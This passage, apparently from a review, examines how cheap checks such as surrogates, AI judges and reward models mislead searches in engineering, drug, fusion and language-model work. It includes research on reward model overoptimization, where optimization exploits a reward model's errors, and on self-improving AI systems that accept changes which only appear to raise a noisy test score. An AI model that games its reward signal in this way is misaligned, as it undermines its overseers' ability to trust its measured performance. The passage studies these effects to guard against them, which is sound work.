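In Ham and colleagues' simulations, the AI correctly classified 80 per cent of faulty items and 80 per cent of sound ones. When such an AI reports a fault, the item is faulty 31 per cent of the time if the overall fault rate is 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of the time if the rate is 20 per cent. A human check of that item therefore provides useful evidence about which rate is correct. When the AI reports no fault, the item is sound 97 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 94 per cent at the higher. On average, a human check after a reported fault provides five to seven times as much evidence as one after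 a clean report.

The table shows the savings compared with the cheaper of two tests, one using only people and one using only the AI. Acquiring an item and running the AI on it each cost 1 unit, and the permitted chance of a wrong decision was 1 per cent in each direction.

| Cost of a human check | Saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | about 0% |

When human checks are very cheap, the AI adds almost nothing, and when they are very expensive, it is best to use the AI alone. When a human check cost 10 units, reducing the permitted error to 0.01 per cent increased the saving to 39 per cent.

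These figures assume that the AI's error rates are already known. If they aren't, Ham and colleagues use a separate pilot in which every item gets both checks, and make the main test more cautious to allow for errors in the pilot's estimates. The pilot continues until it contains enough faulty items and enough sound ones. At a fault rate of 10 per cent, finding 10 faulty items takes about 100 human checks and costs about 1,200 units. The main test costs about 1,090 units, about 620 less than using people alone, so the saving from a single test is smaller than the cost of the pilot. The method makes more sense for a company that tests many similar batches with the same AI checker and can reuse the pilot, provided the checker's error rates stay the same.

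## When search exploits the errors of the cheap check

A surrogate accurate enough to estimate a batch average can still be very wrong about the design it scores highest. That design is usually worse than its score suggests, even when the surrogate is right on average and nobody is deliberately exploiting its errors.

Suppose the true quality of the 1,000 designs has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate adds a random error to each, with the same average and standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the top score. The top-scoring design's expected true quality is therefore about 2.3, half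 the surrogate's prediction.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that even when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. With three options that are all worth 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The average shortfall shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart. In a *Correction to* that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised the shortfall for neighbouring options 1 apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

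Their remedy is to move each score towards the average before believing it:

expected quality = average + (score − average) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors).

The fraction is one half in the example and equals r² whenever the errors are independent of quality. With r = 0.9, the top score would be about 3.6 and the expected quality 2.9. A predictor fitted to trusted results makes this adjustment automatically if its assumptions hold.

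The adjustment corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the engineer would still choose the same design. The engineer can find a better one by running more trusted checks. If the engineer simulates the 50 designs with the highest scores and keeps the best, its expected quality is about 3.2, compared with 3.24 for the best of all 1,000. The best of 50 randomly chosen designs would have an expected quality of about 2.2.

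Those 50 results also show the size of the effect. In the example, the top 50 scores overstate quality by about 1.5, while scores near the mean are right on average. A 90 per cent interval around the winner's surrogate score contains its true quality only about 19 per cent of the time. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) derives intervals that account for the selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2025) reports that a form of the adjustment above gives more accurate estimates and reliable measures of uncertainty.

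### High accuracy is no protection

Suppose a surrogate scores 999 designs exactly right but gives the worst design, whose true quality is −3.2, a score of 3.3, just above the best design's score. The surrogate's scores have a correlation of 0.98 with true quality, but choosing the highest-scoring design selects the worst one in the batch. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that such cases exist however close to perfect the surrogate's overall accuracy is.

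They also found large differences in practice on three design problems, such as choosing settings for a machine-learning model, where they knew the true value of every candidate. Two surrogates built the same way each overrated about 25 per cent of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. But when each was used to pick the highest-scoring candidate from pools of 1,000, one never overrated the pick by that much and the other always did. The difference depended on whether the errors fell on candidates with high scores, which a test on random candidates hardly measures.

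Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the selection step by drawing a pool of candidates, letting the surrogate pick one, running the trusted check on that pick, and repeating with new pools. An engineer with 1,000 scored designs could split them at random into 20 groups of 50 and simulate the top scorer in each. This would measure how far the best of 50 falls short of its surrogate score. The shortfall for the best of 1,000 would be at least as large if errors behave as in the example above.

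Tests on random candidates and tests on a surrogate's top picks can give very different results. Ma and Zhao used 120 trusted checks on random candidates to set a lower bound that the true value should fall below at most 20 per cent of the time. The bound met that target for random candidates, but the true values of up to 99 per cent of the surrogates' top picks fell below it. When they set the bound using 120 checks on top picks instead, at most 15 per cent of top picks fell below it.

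*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that use the same model to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. It finds that the common reassurances of accuracy, stability, calibration and evaluation on held-out data can't rule out spurious gains, even when the data come from a randomized trial. Simple models such as linear regression may be affected more than complex ones.

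### Searching beyond the training data

If errors had the same spread everywhere, searching harder would still find better designs. With a million designs instead of 1,000, the top score in the example rises to 6.9 and its expected quality to 3.4, although the gap between them also grows. The search starts to do real harm when it reaches designs unlike those used to fit the surrogate, where the surrogate's errors are larger and may all be in the same direction.

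*HFORD* (2026), a study of tiny inductors for millimetre-wave chips, describes an "optimization illusion", in which a design meets its target almost exactly according to the surrogate but misses by a wide margin in a full electromagnetic simulation. This happened even though the surrogate did well on held-out data. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), a search that relied on a low-fidelity surrogate did significantly worse at finding designs that block a band of frequencies. It could still find good designs that let a band through, possibly because these were more common in the design space.

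*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on aircraft wings with 38 adjustable dimensions. Its surrogate takes about a second to predict a wing's lift-to-drag ratio, while a full flow simulation takes about 30 core-hours and often fails to return a valid result. The surrogate learned only from successful simulations, so it gives high scores to many wings that can't be simulated. Each search could use 4,096 surrogate scores and 32 simulations. The table shows the share of simulations that returned a valid result for three versions of the same search algorithm.

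| Use of simulation results | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| Reorder a fixed list of designs | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Guide the search for new designs | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Refitting between checks helped only when it changed which designs the search proposed. The designs a surrogate scores highest share the same faults, so reordering a fixed list of them achieves little. After 32 simulations, the guided search had found a usable wing in all ten runs at medium and high lift, while the other two versions had found one in four or five of the ten. The usable wings from those two versions were slightly better, with an average ratio at medium lift of 33.2, compared with 33.0 for the guided search. The versions also spread their surrogate scores differently over the search, so refitting may not explain the whole difference.

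Uncertainty estimates are least reliable in the same unfamiliar regions. A Gaussian process's standard deviation there depends on assumptions that only data from those regions could test. Yang and colleagues trained three standard models to predict which wings would fail in simulation, then measured how often each model ranked a failing wing as riskier than a sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.65 to 0.71 on wings like those in the training data, but only 0.41 to 0.52 on wings that the searches proposed for low lift.

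Plotting trusted results against surrogate scores helps to separate the two causes of disappointment. If the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, the plot follows a straight line with a slope of r², so higher scores still mean better designs on average. If the line flattens or turns down among the highest scores, the search has probably gone beyond what the surrogate learned. A falling success rate is a weaker sign, because the search may be trying riskier designs while keeping its good ones. This may have happened when Yang and colleagues had an AI agent search for high-lift wings. The agent got valid results from 85 per cent of its first four simulations and only 62.5 per cent of its first 16, but its best wing kept improving.

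Pessimistic scoring, such as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each prediction, has some support. It suits a final choice made without a trusted check, while optimistic scoring, such as the upper confidence bound, suits a search in which a trusted check will follow. Ma and Zhao tested surrogates trained to predict a value that the true value should exceed 80 per cent of the time. Two of them met this target for their top picks in every test. For a third, built the same way for another problem, the true value fell short of the prediction for 30 per cent of the top picks from pools of 100, more than the intended 20 per cent, so even a pessimistic surrogate needs testing on its top picks. Another option is to stay near tested designs, as trust-region methods do. *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling* (Ha and Mueller, 2025) adds a rule to stop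 relying on a low-fidelity model when its recent suggestions have failed.

Refitting can also go wrong if all the new data come from designs the surrogate rates highly. In Ma and Zhao's simulations, a surrogate refitted only on such designs needed 1,800 trusted results to reach a reliability standard that took 600 with randomly chosen designs. Some runs kept sampling a mediocre region that looked promising and never learned about the best one. Adding the surrogate's own predictions to the data as if they were trusted results is even worse. Ma and Zhao construct a case where this makes a search certify the wrong design every time without running any trusted checks.

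### Over-optimized reward models

Many developers train language models using a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which answers they will prefer. The reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, and in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a search pushes its score too high. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The large model's scores for these answers rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

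For a search that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they found that

true gain = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, so d measures how strongly the search selects. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true gain would peak at 1.25 when the search chose from about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 when it chose from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

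Random error of the kind in the first example can't explain the fall, because it would only make the gain smaller than predicted. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well after the extra length stops helping. They estimate that refitting the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, with fresh labels each time, would add an amount proportional to ln k to the true score. The estimate assumes the constants stay the same after each refit, and it leaves the loss from random error unchanged.

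More preference data also allows a harder search, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained newer reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of ln M and d²),

where M is the number of comparisons. Since d² is close to ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons can support a search over about ten times as many answers. But increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. The measured peaks fitted the square root of ln M well, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels, although ln M itself fitted almost as well. As in the 2022 study, a large reward model stood in for people.

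Using several reward models can help, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports, but it can't remove errors that all the models share.

A related problem affects AI systems that revise themselves and keep any change that raises a test score. If a change makes the system 1 point worse and the test has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will still appear to help 16 per cent of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the test overstates the value of such accepted changes. Here the overstatement is about 1.5 points on average, so a loss of 1 point looks like a gain of 0.5. Retesting accepted changes on fresh questions would expose many of the harmful ones.

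### Judges that go out of date

A cheap check can also become less accurate when the outputs it judges change, even if no search is exploiting its errors. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to pick the correct one of two answers to competition mathematics problems. The training answers came from four weaker, mostly older language models. Every judge was less accurate on answers from five stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

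Part of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Outdated training also contributed, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers. These new judges were nearly as good as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, and sometimes better. For two of the three judges tested this way, training the old judge further on new answers worked about as well as training from scratch. Most judges were also up to 10 points less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, so a test that reuses training questions will overstate their accuracy.

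The decline shows up as falling agreement between the judge and fresh trusted labels on the newest model's outputs. The judge's own approval rate won't reveal it, as the experiment by Rajput and colleagues showed. Ma and Zhao found that repeating an audit takes few trusted checks. After they changed what counted as a good candidate, 120 new checks were enough to set a reliable minimum value for the surrogate's picks in all 24 cases.

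### Good designs that nobody tests

A strict filter makes the opposite mistake, rejecting designs that would have passed. In the first example, the best of the 1,000 designs scores in the top 50 about 80 per cent of the time, but in the top 10 only about half the time. If the best design belongs to an unusual family that the surrogate underrates by 3 points, its chance of reaching the top 50 falls to about 2 per cent.

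This error does not show up in the results, and the hit rate can still look excellent. Pessimistic scoring makes the error more likely because predictions are most uncertain for unusual designs. Yang and colleagues describe an AI agent that put off testing one family of wings, partly because its own additional models disagreed with the surrogate. For the wing it eventually tested from that family, those models had predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of 22.9 and the surrogate had predicted 24.85, while the simulation gave 24.89.

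The only direct remedy is to run some trusted checks on rejected candidates. The closest evidence comes from Ma and Zhao, who repeatedly compared a surrogate's pick with one random candidate from outside the pool and counted how often the random one was clearly better. With 120 comparisons per surrogate, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how far the surrogate's picks fell short of the best available. The correlation between overall accuracy and this shortfall was as low as 0.33 on one problem.

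Such comparisons can show that a filter is poor, but proving that it is good takes far more trusted checks. If 1 per cent of random candidates beat the winner, 50 comparisons would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. In one simulated problem, Ma and Zhao needed 6,742 trusted checks to certify that picks from pools of 100 would be close to the best at least 90 per cent of the time. With a small budget, it makes sense to check some rejected candidates chosen at random and some from families that are rare in the surrogate's training data.

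### When the trusted check is wrong

All these remedies rely on the trusted check being right. Before simulating a wing, Yang and colleagues' software divides the space around it into a mesh of small cells, and this step failed for many designs. When they later retried 1,913 of the failed designs with more layers of cells, 604 produced an acceptable mesh. Some of those might still have failed in the flow simulation, but the original failures didn't prove that the wings were unusable. A search that learns from such failures will avoid designs that may be good.

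Repeating the same check doesn't reveal this kind of error. When Yang and colleagues evaluated the same wing more than once, the runs agreed in 800 of 809 cases on whether it gave a valid result. A different method, such as a finer mesh, another simulation code or a physical test, is more informative. Recording why a check failed is also useful. Time limits accounted for 31 per cent of the failures in the comparison of search algorithms, and some of those designs might have succeeded on a faster computer.

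Laboratory tests have random errors too, so the optimizer's curse applies to them. If 50 designs are equally good and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best result will overstate its design's true performance by about 4.5 points on average. A second, independent test of the winner gives an unbiased estimate.

Errors in trusted results can also go unnoticed until someone outside the project checks them. Ma and Zhao recall an autonomous laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks, guided by AI predictions of which materials would be stable. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known. Human judgements can be wrong in a similar way, and Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. A reward model that predicted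 those labels perfectly would still reward the wrong answers, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

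## Results in laboratories and engineering design

Measuring how much a low-fidelity check saves requires a second search with the same budget but without that check. Teams rarely do this in real campaigns because few have the budget to run a search twice. Some researchers make the comparison on past data or with a simpler model. Others calculate afterwards what a longer search would have required, and many report only what they found.

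The table lists the campaigns with the most detailed records. ITER, in France, and SPARC, in the United States, are experimental fusion reactors under construction.

| Campaign | Cheap check | Trusted check | Trusted checks run | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug search on past data | docking; single-dose test | dose-response test | varied by method | four other methods, equal budget |
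| Live drug search | docking; single-dose test | dose-response test | 8 selected, 5 completed | nothing |
| ITER prediction | Gaussian processes | turbulence simulation | 70 | standard solver, on a faster turbulence model |
| SPARC, 12 scenarios | Gaussian processes | turbulence simulation | 426 | estimated cost of starting afresh |
| Aircraft wing | coarse mesh | finer mesh | 12 at the start of each search, then as chosen | other rules for choosing the mesh, equal budget |

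### Drug molecules

McDonald and colleagues first tested their method on five protein targets for which laboratories had already measured the potency of several hundred to 2,500 molecules. In each round, every method had a budget equal to the cost of full dose-response tests on 2 per cent of the molecules. They compared their method with a search that used only full tests, a traditional funnel, a funnel that also learned from the cheap tests, and random selection.

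Their own method gives cheaper tests a larger variance, then picks the combination of molecule and test with the highest expected improvement. It therefore tends to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones as the uncertainty falls. On complement factor D, an immune system protein, it found the most potent 2 per cent of molecules about 30 per cent faster than the next best method. After sampling 18 per cent of the molecules, it had found 70 per cent of the top 1 per cent.

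On other targets, the multi-fidelity method did worse than the alternatives. Funnels did best where the cheap and full tests agreed closely, because the full tests had little left to correct. Where the tests hardly agreed and the molecules were few and similar, using full tests alone worked better. McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern when they built sets of 1,000 molecules from a sixth target and varied the molecules' diversity and the correlation between the cheap and full tests.

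A moderate correlation was therefore best for this method, which seems to conflict with the rule of thumb that r should be above about 0.9. This may be partly because the predictor uses a molecule's structure to learn where docking is reliable, which a single overall correlation can't show. The test was also somewhat artificial, because no single-dose results existed for these molecules and McDonald and colleagues had to calculate them from the dose-response results with a standard formula. Real single-dose tests would probably be less informative.

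The live search was for molecules that block histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. Most existing inhibitors contain hydroxamate, a chemical group that makes them hard to deliver to the right place in the body, so the search excluded it. A generator proposed about 5,000 molecules, and a robotic laboratory made the ones selected for single-dose tests and ran those tests.

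| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Docked | 3,385 | 380 |
| Selected for a single-dose test | 261 | 336 |
| Synthesis attempted | 79 | 106 |
| Synthesis succeeded | 40 | 70 |
| Selected for a dose-response test | 0 | 8 |

Chemists made the last eight molecules by hand, and five gave results. After a month's work, the search had found several inhibitors effective at concentrations below one micromolar, but none was as potent as trichostatin A, a natural inhibitor. Docking could be badly wrong. The molecule it ranked highest in the first round blocked only 11 per cent of the enzyme's activity in the second.

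Nobody ran a rival method on these molecules, so the campaign shows that the procedure works in a laboratory but not that it saved anything. It also shows that molecules can be hard to make, which the comparison on past data did not account for. The algorithm selected 597 molecules for single-dose tests, and the laboratory managed to make 110. An allocation rule that assigns the same cost to every test of a given type ignores this difficulty.

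### Fusion reactors

A tokamak, the type of reactor used for ITER and SPARC, holds hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Turbulence carries heat outwards, so predicting the reactor's power means finding the temperatures and densities at which the losses balance the heating. *Enhancing predictive capabilities in fusion burning plasmas through surrogate-based optimization* (Rodriguez-Fernandez, Howard and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this called PORTALS. Its trusted check is a detailed simulation of the turbulence. Each check of one set of temperatures and densities covers five distances from the centre and takes about 720 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

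1. Simulate a starting guess, then adjust it four times with a simple rule, simulating each version.
2. Fit Gaussian processes that predict the flow of heat and particles at each distance from the centre.
3. Use them to find the temperatures and densities at which the losses should balance the heating.
4. Run the full simulation there. If the flows balance within its margin of error, stop. Otherwise add the results to the data and return to step 2.

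Unlike most acquisition functions, Step 3 uses only the best guesses and gives no bonus for uncertainty. The method can still learn quickly because the turbulence at one distance depends only on conditions there. With three quantities to predict at five distances, the search has 15 unknowns, but each Gaussian process needs at most six inputs. The final answer always comes from the full simulation, not the surrogates.

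Howard, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Performance and Turbulence in ITER Burning Plasmas*, used PORTALS to predict ITER's main operating scenario. The search took 70 simulations over 14 rounds. It predicted 498 megawatts of fusion power from about 53 megawatts of heating, a ratio (called the gain, or Q) of 9.4, close to ITER's goal of 10.

Howard and colleagues put PORTALS's speed-up over standard solvers at four to six times. The 2023 comparison used a fast approximate model of turbulence on three plasmas. Nobody measured the speed-up with the full simulation, because running both methods that way would have taken too much computing. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues varied the standard solver's settings one at a time and acknowledge that this may not show its best performance. An even simpler method sometimes did as well as PORTALS, but it was sensitive to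 its step size and could get stuck.

Refitting the surrogates also takes about 10 minutes a round, which reduces the speed-up. If PORTALS needs a fifth as many rounds, it saves time only when T + 10 < 5T, where T is the length of a turbulence calculation in minutes, so T must be more than 2.5. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues recommend the method for calculations longer than about 3 minutes. The full simulation takes hours, so the refitting time hardly matters.

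Reusing the surrogates saved more simulations for SPARC. Rodriguez-Fernandez, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO*, predicted 12 scenarios with different heating powers and edge conditions. The first took 12 rounds, and the rest took about five each because they started with the earlier results. All 12 scenarios took 71 rounds, or 426 simulations, since each round ran one simulation at each of six distances. Starting afresh each time might have taken 144 rounds, so reuse roughly halved the number of simulations, but this saving is estimated rather than measured. Reuse works only while the shape of the plasma and the other fixed conditions stay the same.

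### An aircraft wing with constraints

In *Multi-fidelity approaches for general constrained Bayesian optimization with application to aircraft design*, Cordelier, Diouane and colleagues (2026) looked for the wing design that minimizes fuel burn. They varied 11 numbers that set the wing's angle to the airflow, its twist and the thickness of its main beam. Lift had to equal weight, and the structure had to be strong enough. The checks used the vortex lattice method on either a coarse mesh or a finer one, which took 30 times as much computation per run.

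The correlation between coarse-mesh and fine-mesh results was 0.99 for fuel burn and 0.98 for lift, but only 0.70 for structural strength. The usual rule chooses a mesh based only on fuel burn, so it can keep using the coarse mesh when strength is the main source of uncertainty. Cordelier and colleagues proposed choosing the better mesh separately for fuel burn and for each constraint, then using the finer mesh if it is the better choice for any of them.

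With the same budget, this rule solved the problem 9 to 200 per cent more often than the usual one across 25 starting samples (the abstract gives the range as 86 to 200 per cent). The advantage was larger when the standard for a solution was stricter. This is a fair comparison between two ways of choosing the mesh, but it doesn't measure how much the coarse mesh saved, because no search with the same method used only the fine mesh on this problem.

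The search also needed a manual correction. Its selection rule divides the expected reduction in variance by the square of the computing time. A fine run also requires a coarse run at the same design, and the two together take 31 times as long as a coarse run alone. The rule therefore selects the fine mesh only if it is expected to remove at least 31², or 961, times as much variance. The searches hardly ever used the fine mesh until Cordelier and colleagues entered a time ratio of 10 instead of 30, which lowered the factor to 121.

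The trusted check here, a vortex lattice calculation, is also not very accurate. It ignores the air's viscosity, and other aerodynamic studies use it as the low-fidelity check. The result is therefore better evidence about how to allocate runs than about how to design a wing.

### Crystals

GNoME, a search for new crystals that Google DeepMind published in 2023, used neural networks to filter candidates and quantum-mechanical calculations to test their stability. It retrained the networks on the results of each round. In one of its two branches, the share of tested candidates that proved stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. The search as a whole listed about 380,000 stable crystals. The rise shows that the networks got better at predicting the results of the calculations, but not that GNoME needed fewer calculations than another method would have. The calculations also don't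 establish that the crystals can be made or would be useful.

Laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time of publication. But in 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were minor variations on known materials.

### How far the savings carry over

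When methods are compared on equal budgets, the savings are mostly moderate and depend heavily on the problem. *Multi-fidelity learning in materials informatics* describes a simulated search for materials that absorb visible light, in which adding quantum calculations to experimental data sped up early discovery by 20 to 60 per cent. According to the review, such methods can also do worse when the lower-fidelity data are biased or only weakly related to the trusted results. In chemistry tests by Judge and colleagues, the lower-fidelity check helped on only two of four problems.

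Much larger figures usually come from comparing a surrogate's running time with that of the simulations it reproduces. In *Machine-learning surrogate models for nonlinear energetic-particle transport predictions in ITER* (2026), surrogates reproduce in a few seconds results that took 2,528 GPU-hours to simulate, a reduction of five to six orders of magnitude. But those simulations supplied the surrogates' training data, so the GPU-hours had already been spent. The surrogates save computing time only when they accurately answer questions that would otherwise need new simulations.

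Some methods do no better than much simpler ones. Cordelier and colleagues also compared their search on simple test functions with one that used only the trusted check and with two rival multi-fidelity methods. On the three functions where the low-fidelity source was closely related to the trusted one, their method and the trusted-only search both solved all 75 cases within the budget, but the two rivals did not. Khan and colleagues' committees of small networks likewise did no better than random choice.

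Defenders of these methods can attribute the failures to poor set-up. The two rival methods run on the test functions multiply their scores by the chance of meeting the constraints, which can shrink the scores to almost nothing. Khan and colleagues' networks had few labelled examples. In the larger comparison by Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, one method clearly beat random choice. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues likewise found that a lower-fidelity source was worthwhile when it was cheap and accurate enough.

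These replies are reasonable, but they explain the failures after the fact. Someone with a small budget may also have few labelled examples and not know how accurate the low-fidelity source is. Published successes also tend to come from teams that know their problem well. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues say that PORTALS still needs an expert to set up the simulations and judge when the search has converged, and the reported savings don't include the expert's time. A new user will probably save less than the published figures.

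### Designs that nobody has built

PORTALS corrects its surrogates with full simulations, but correcting the simulations behind its fusion predictions requires results from a working reactor. SPARC was about 80 per cent complete in August 2026, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). The company building it published *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) that month, before the reactor could provide any results.

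A ready-made surrogate is of little help with a new type of machine. Rodriguez-Fernandez, Howard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accelerating integrated modeling with surrogate-based optimization* that full physics models remain essential where no validated surrogate exists or the physics still needs testing. A faster model's accuracy can also vary between machines. The fast turbulence model had already predicted temperatures and densities close to those from the full simulation for ITER, but the two differed significantly on how particles move in SPARC's main scenario.

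Full simulations can disagree too. Di Siena, Bourdelle and colleagues (2025), in *First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma*, simulated most of the plasma core as a whole instead of at separate distances from the centre. Their main runs took 60,000 node-hours (a node is one computer in a cluster), versus about 2,500 for Howard and colleagues' 70 simulations. They predicted a gain of 12.2, while a faster model gave 8.5 for almost the same scenario. Howard and colleagues predicted 9.4, but the two studies also assumed slightly different heating and magnetic fields and fixed the outer conditions at different places, so the gap between them isn't purely a difference between simulators. All three predictions are well above 5, a common threshold for a plasma that mostly heats itself, but they fall on both sides of ITER's goal of 10.

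Agreement between simulations wouldn't show that they are correct either, since they can leave out the same effects. Di Siena and colleagues, for example, postponed studying how alpha particles, the fast helium nuclei that fusion produces, affect turbulence.

The sensitivity of the turbulence is partly reassuring. When Di Siena and colleagues changed the temperature and density gradients by 10 per cent, the heat flow changed by up to 100 per cent. Read the other way round, a 20 per cent error in the simulated heat flow might shift the predicted gradient by only about 2 per cent. But if turbulence holds the gradients nearly fixed, the temperature in the core depends mainly on the temperature at the edge:

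core temperature = edge temperature × exp(sum of the relative gradients from edge to core).

If the relative gradients stay the same, doubling the edge temperature doubles the core temperature. In their 2024 study of SPARC, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues had no reliable way to predict the edge temperature, so they assumed a range of 0.9 to 2.3 kiloelectronvolts, based on about 2,000 discharges in Alcator C-Mod, an older and smaller tokamak. By this rule, that range alone changes the core temperature by a factor of about 2.6. They concluded that SPARC's fusion performance would depend strongly on the pressure near the edge. The 2026 version of PORTALS can replace the assumed temperature with a prediction from separate models of the edge, but that prediction also needs testing.

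Until a new machine runs, measurements from older machines are the closest thing to a trusted result. Researchers have compared PORTALS with experiments on the DIII-D tokamak in a plasma shaped like ITER's, and Di Siena and colleagues' method with a record-setting discharge at JET, a large European tokamak. Such tests can expose faults in the simulated physics, but they can't show how large the errors will be under conditions that no machine has reached. Reporting a range of outcomes for the uncertain inputs, as the SPARC study did, is therefore more honest than reporting a single gain with a margin that covers only the simulation's noise.

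SPARC's operators plan to begin with a simpler operating mode that should still produce more fusion power than the heating power put in. Those first runs will provide trusted results before the machine attempts its most demanding scenarios. The largest known gap in the predictions is at the plasma's edge, so measuring the edge early would probably improve the predictions more than running another few hundred simulations of the core.

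## Spending expert time on the outputs of AI systems

The trusted check on an AI system's code, hypotheses or answers is often an expert's review or a laboratory experiment. Two studies from 2026 show the effects of AI speeding up everything except that check.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. For 44 per cent, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs. Hall warns that the participants were recruited through online panels, which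 may overrepresent frequent AI users. As Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, the survey didn't assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, so it can't show how much science loses by the delay.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 software developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output of code changes with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

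Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled, while the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. Counting every approval as a trusted check would therefore overstate how much checking took place. The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

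### Sending only doubtful labels to people

To train a reward model with fewer human comparisons, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, asked people to label only the pairs of answers that an AI had probably got wrong:

1. A general-purpose language model picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those choices and scores both answers in each pair. The gap is the score of the AI's choice minus the score of the other answer.
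3. If the gap is large and positive, the AI's label stays. If it is large and negative, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People label pairs whose gaps lie just above the point where reversal starts.
5. The reward model trains again on the corrected labels, and the process repeats.

The method sets its cut-offs from the point where the ranked gaps start to rise steeply. If that point is +3, gaps above 3 count as large and gaps below −3 lead to a reversal. On two standard sets of comparisons, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, the method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels.

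Its weak point is step 3. The reward model learned from the AI's own labels, so a mistake that the AI makes consistently can produce a large positive gap, and nobody checks that pair. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the large positive gaps at the start. The sample is less than 0.1 per cent of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. It would reveal that the AI had misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a mistake that affects only one pair in a hundred.

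*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger labelling project, in which human effort covered only a couple of per cent of the final training data but accounted for most of the improvement. Adding 12 million pairs without careful selection hardly improved the reward model.

An expert's answer is more useful if it changes how the AI labels everything else. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a system that shows experts the cases on which several models disagree, then uses their feedback to revise the codebook, the written instructions that the models follow. The revised codebook ultimately did better than one that experts had developed by hand. Like any committee-based method, the system would still miss cases on which all the models make the same mistake.

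### Many weak labels or a few expert ones

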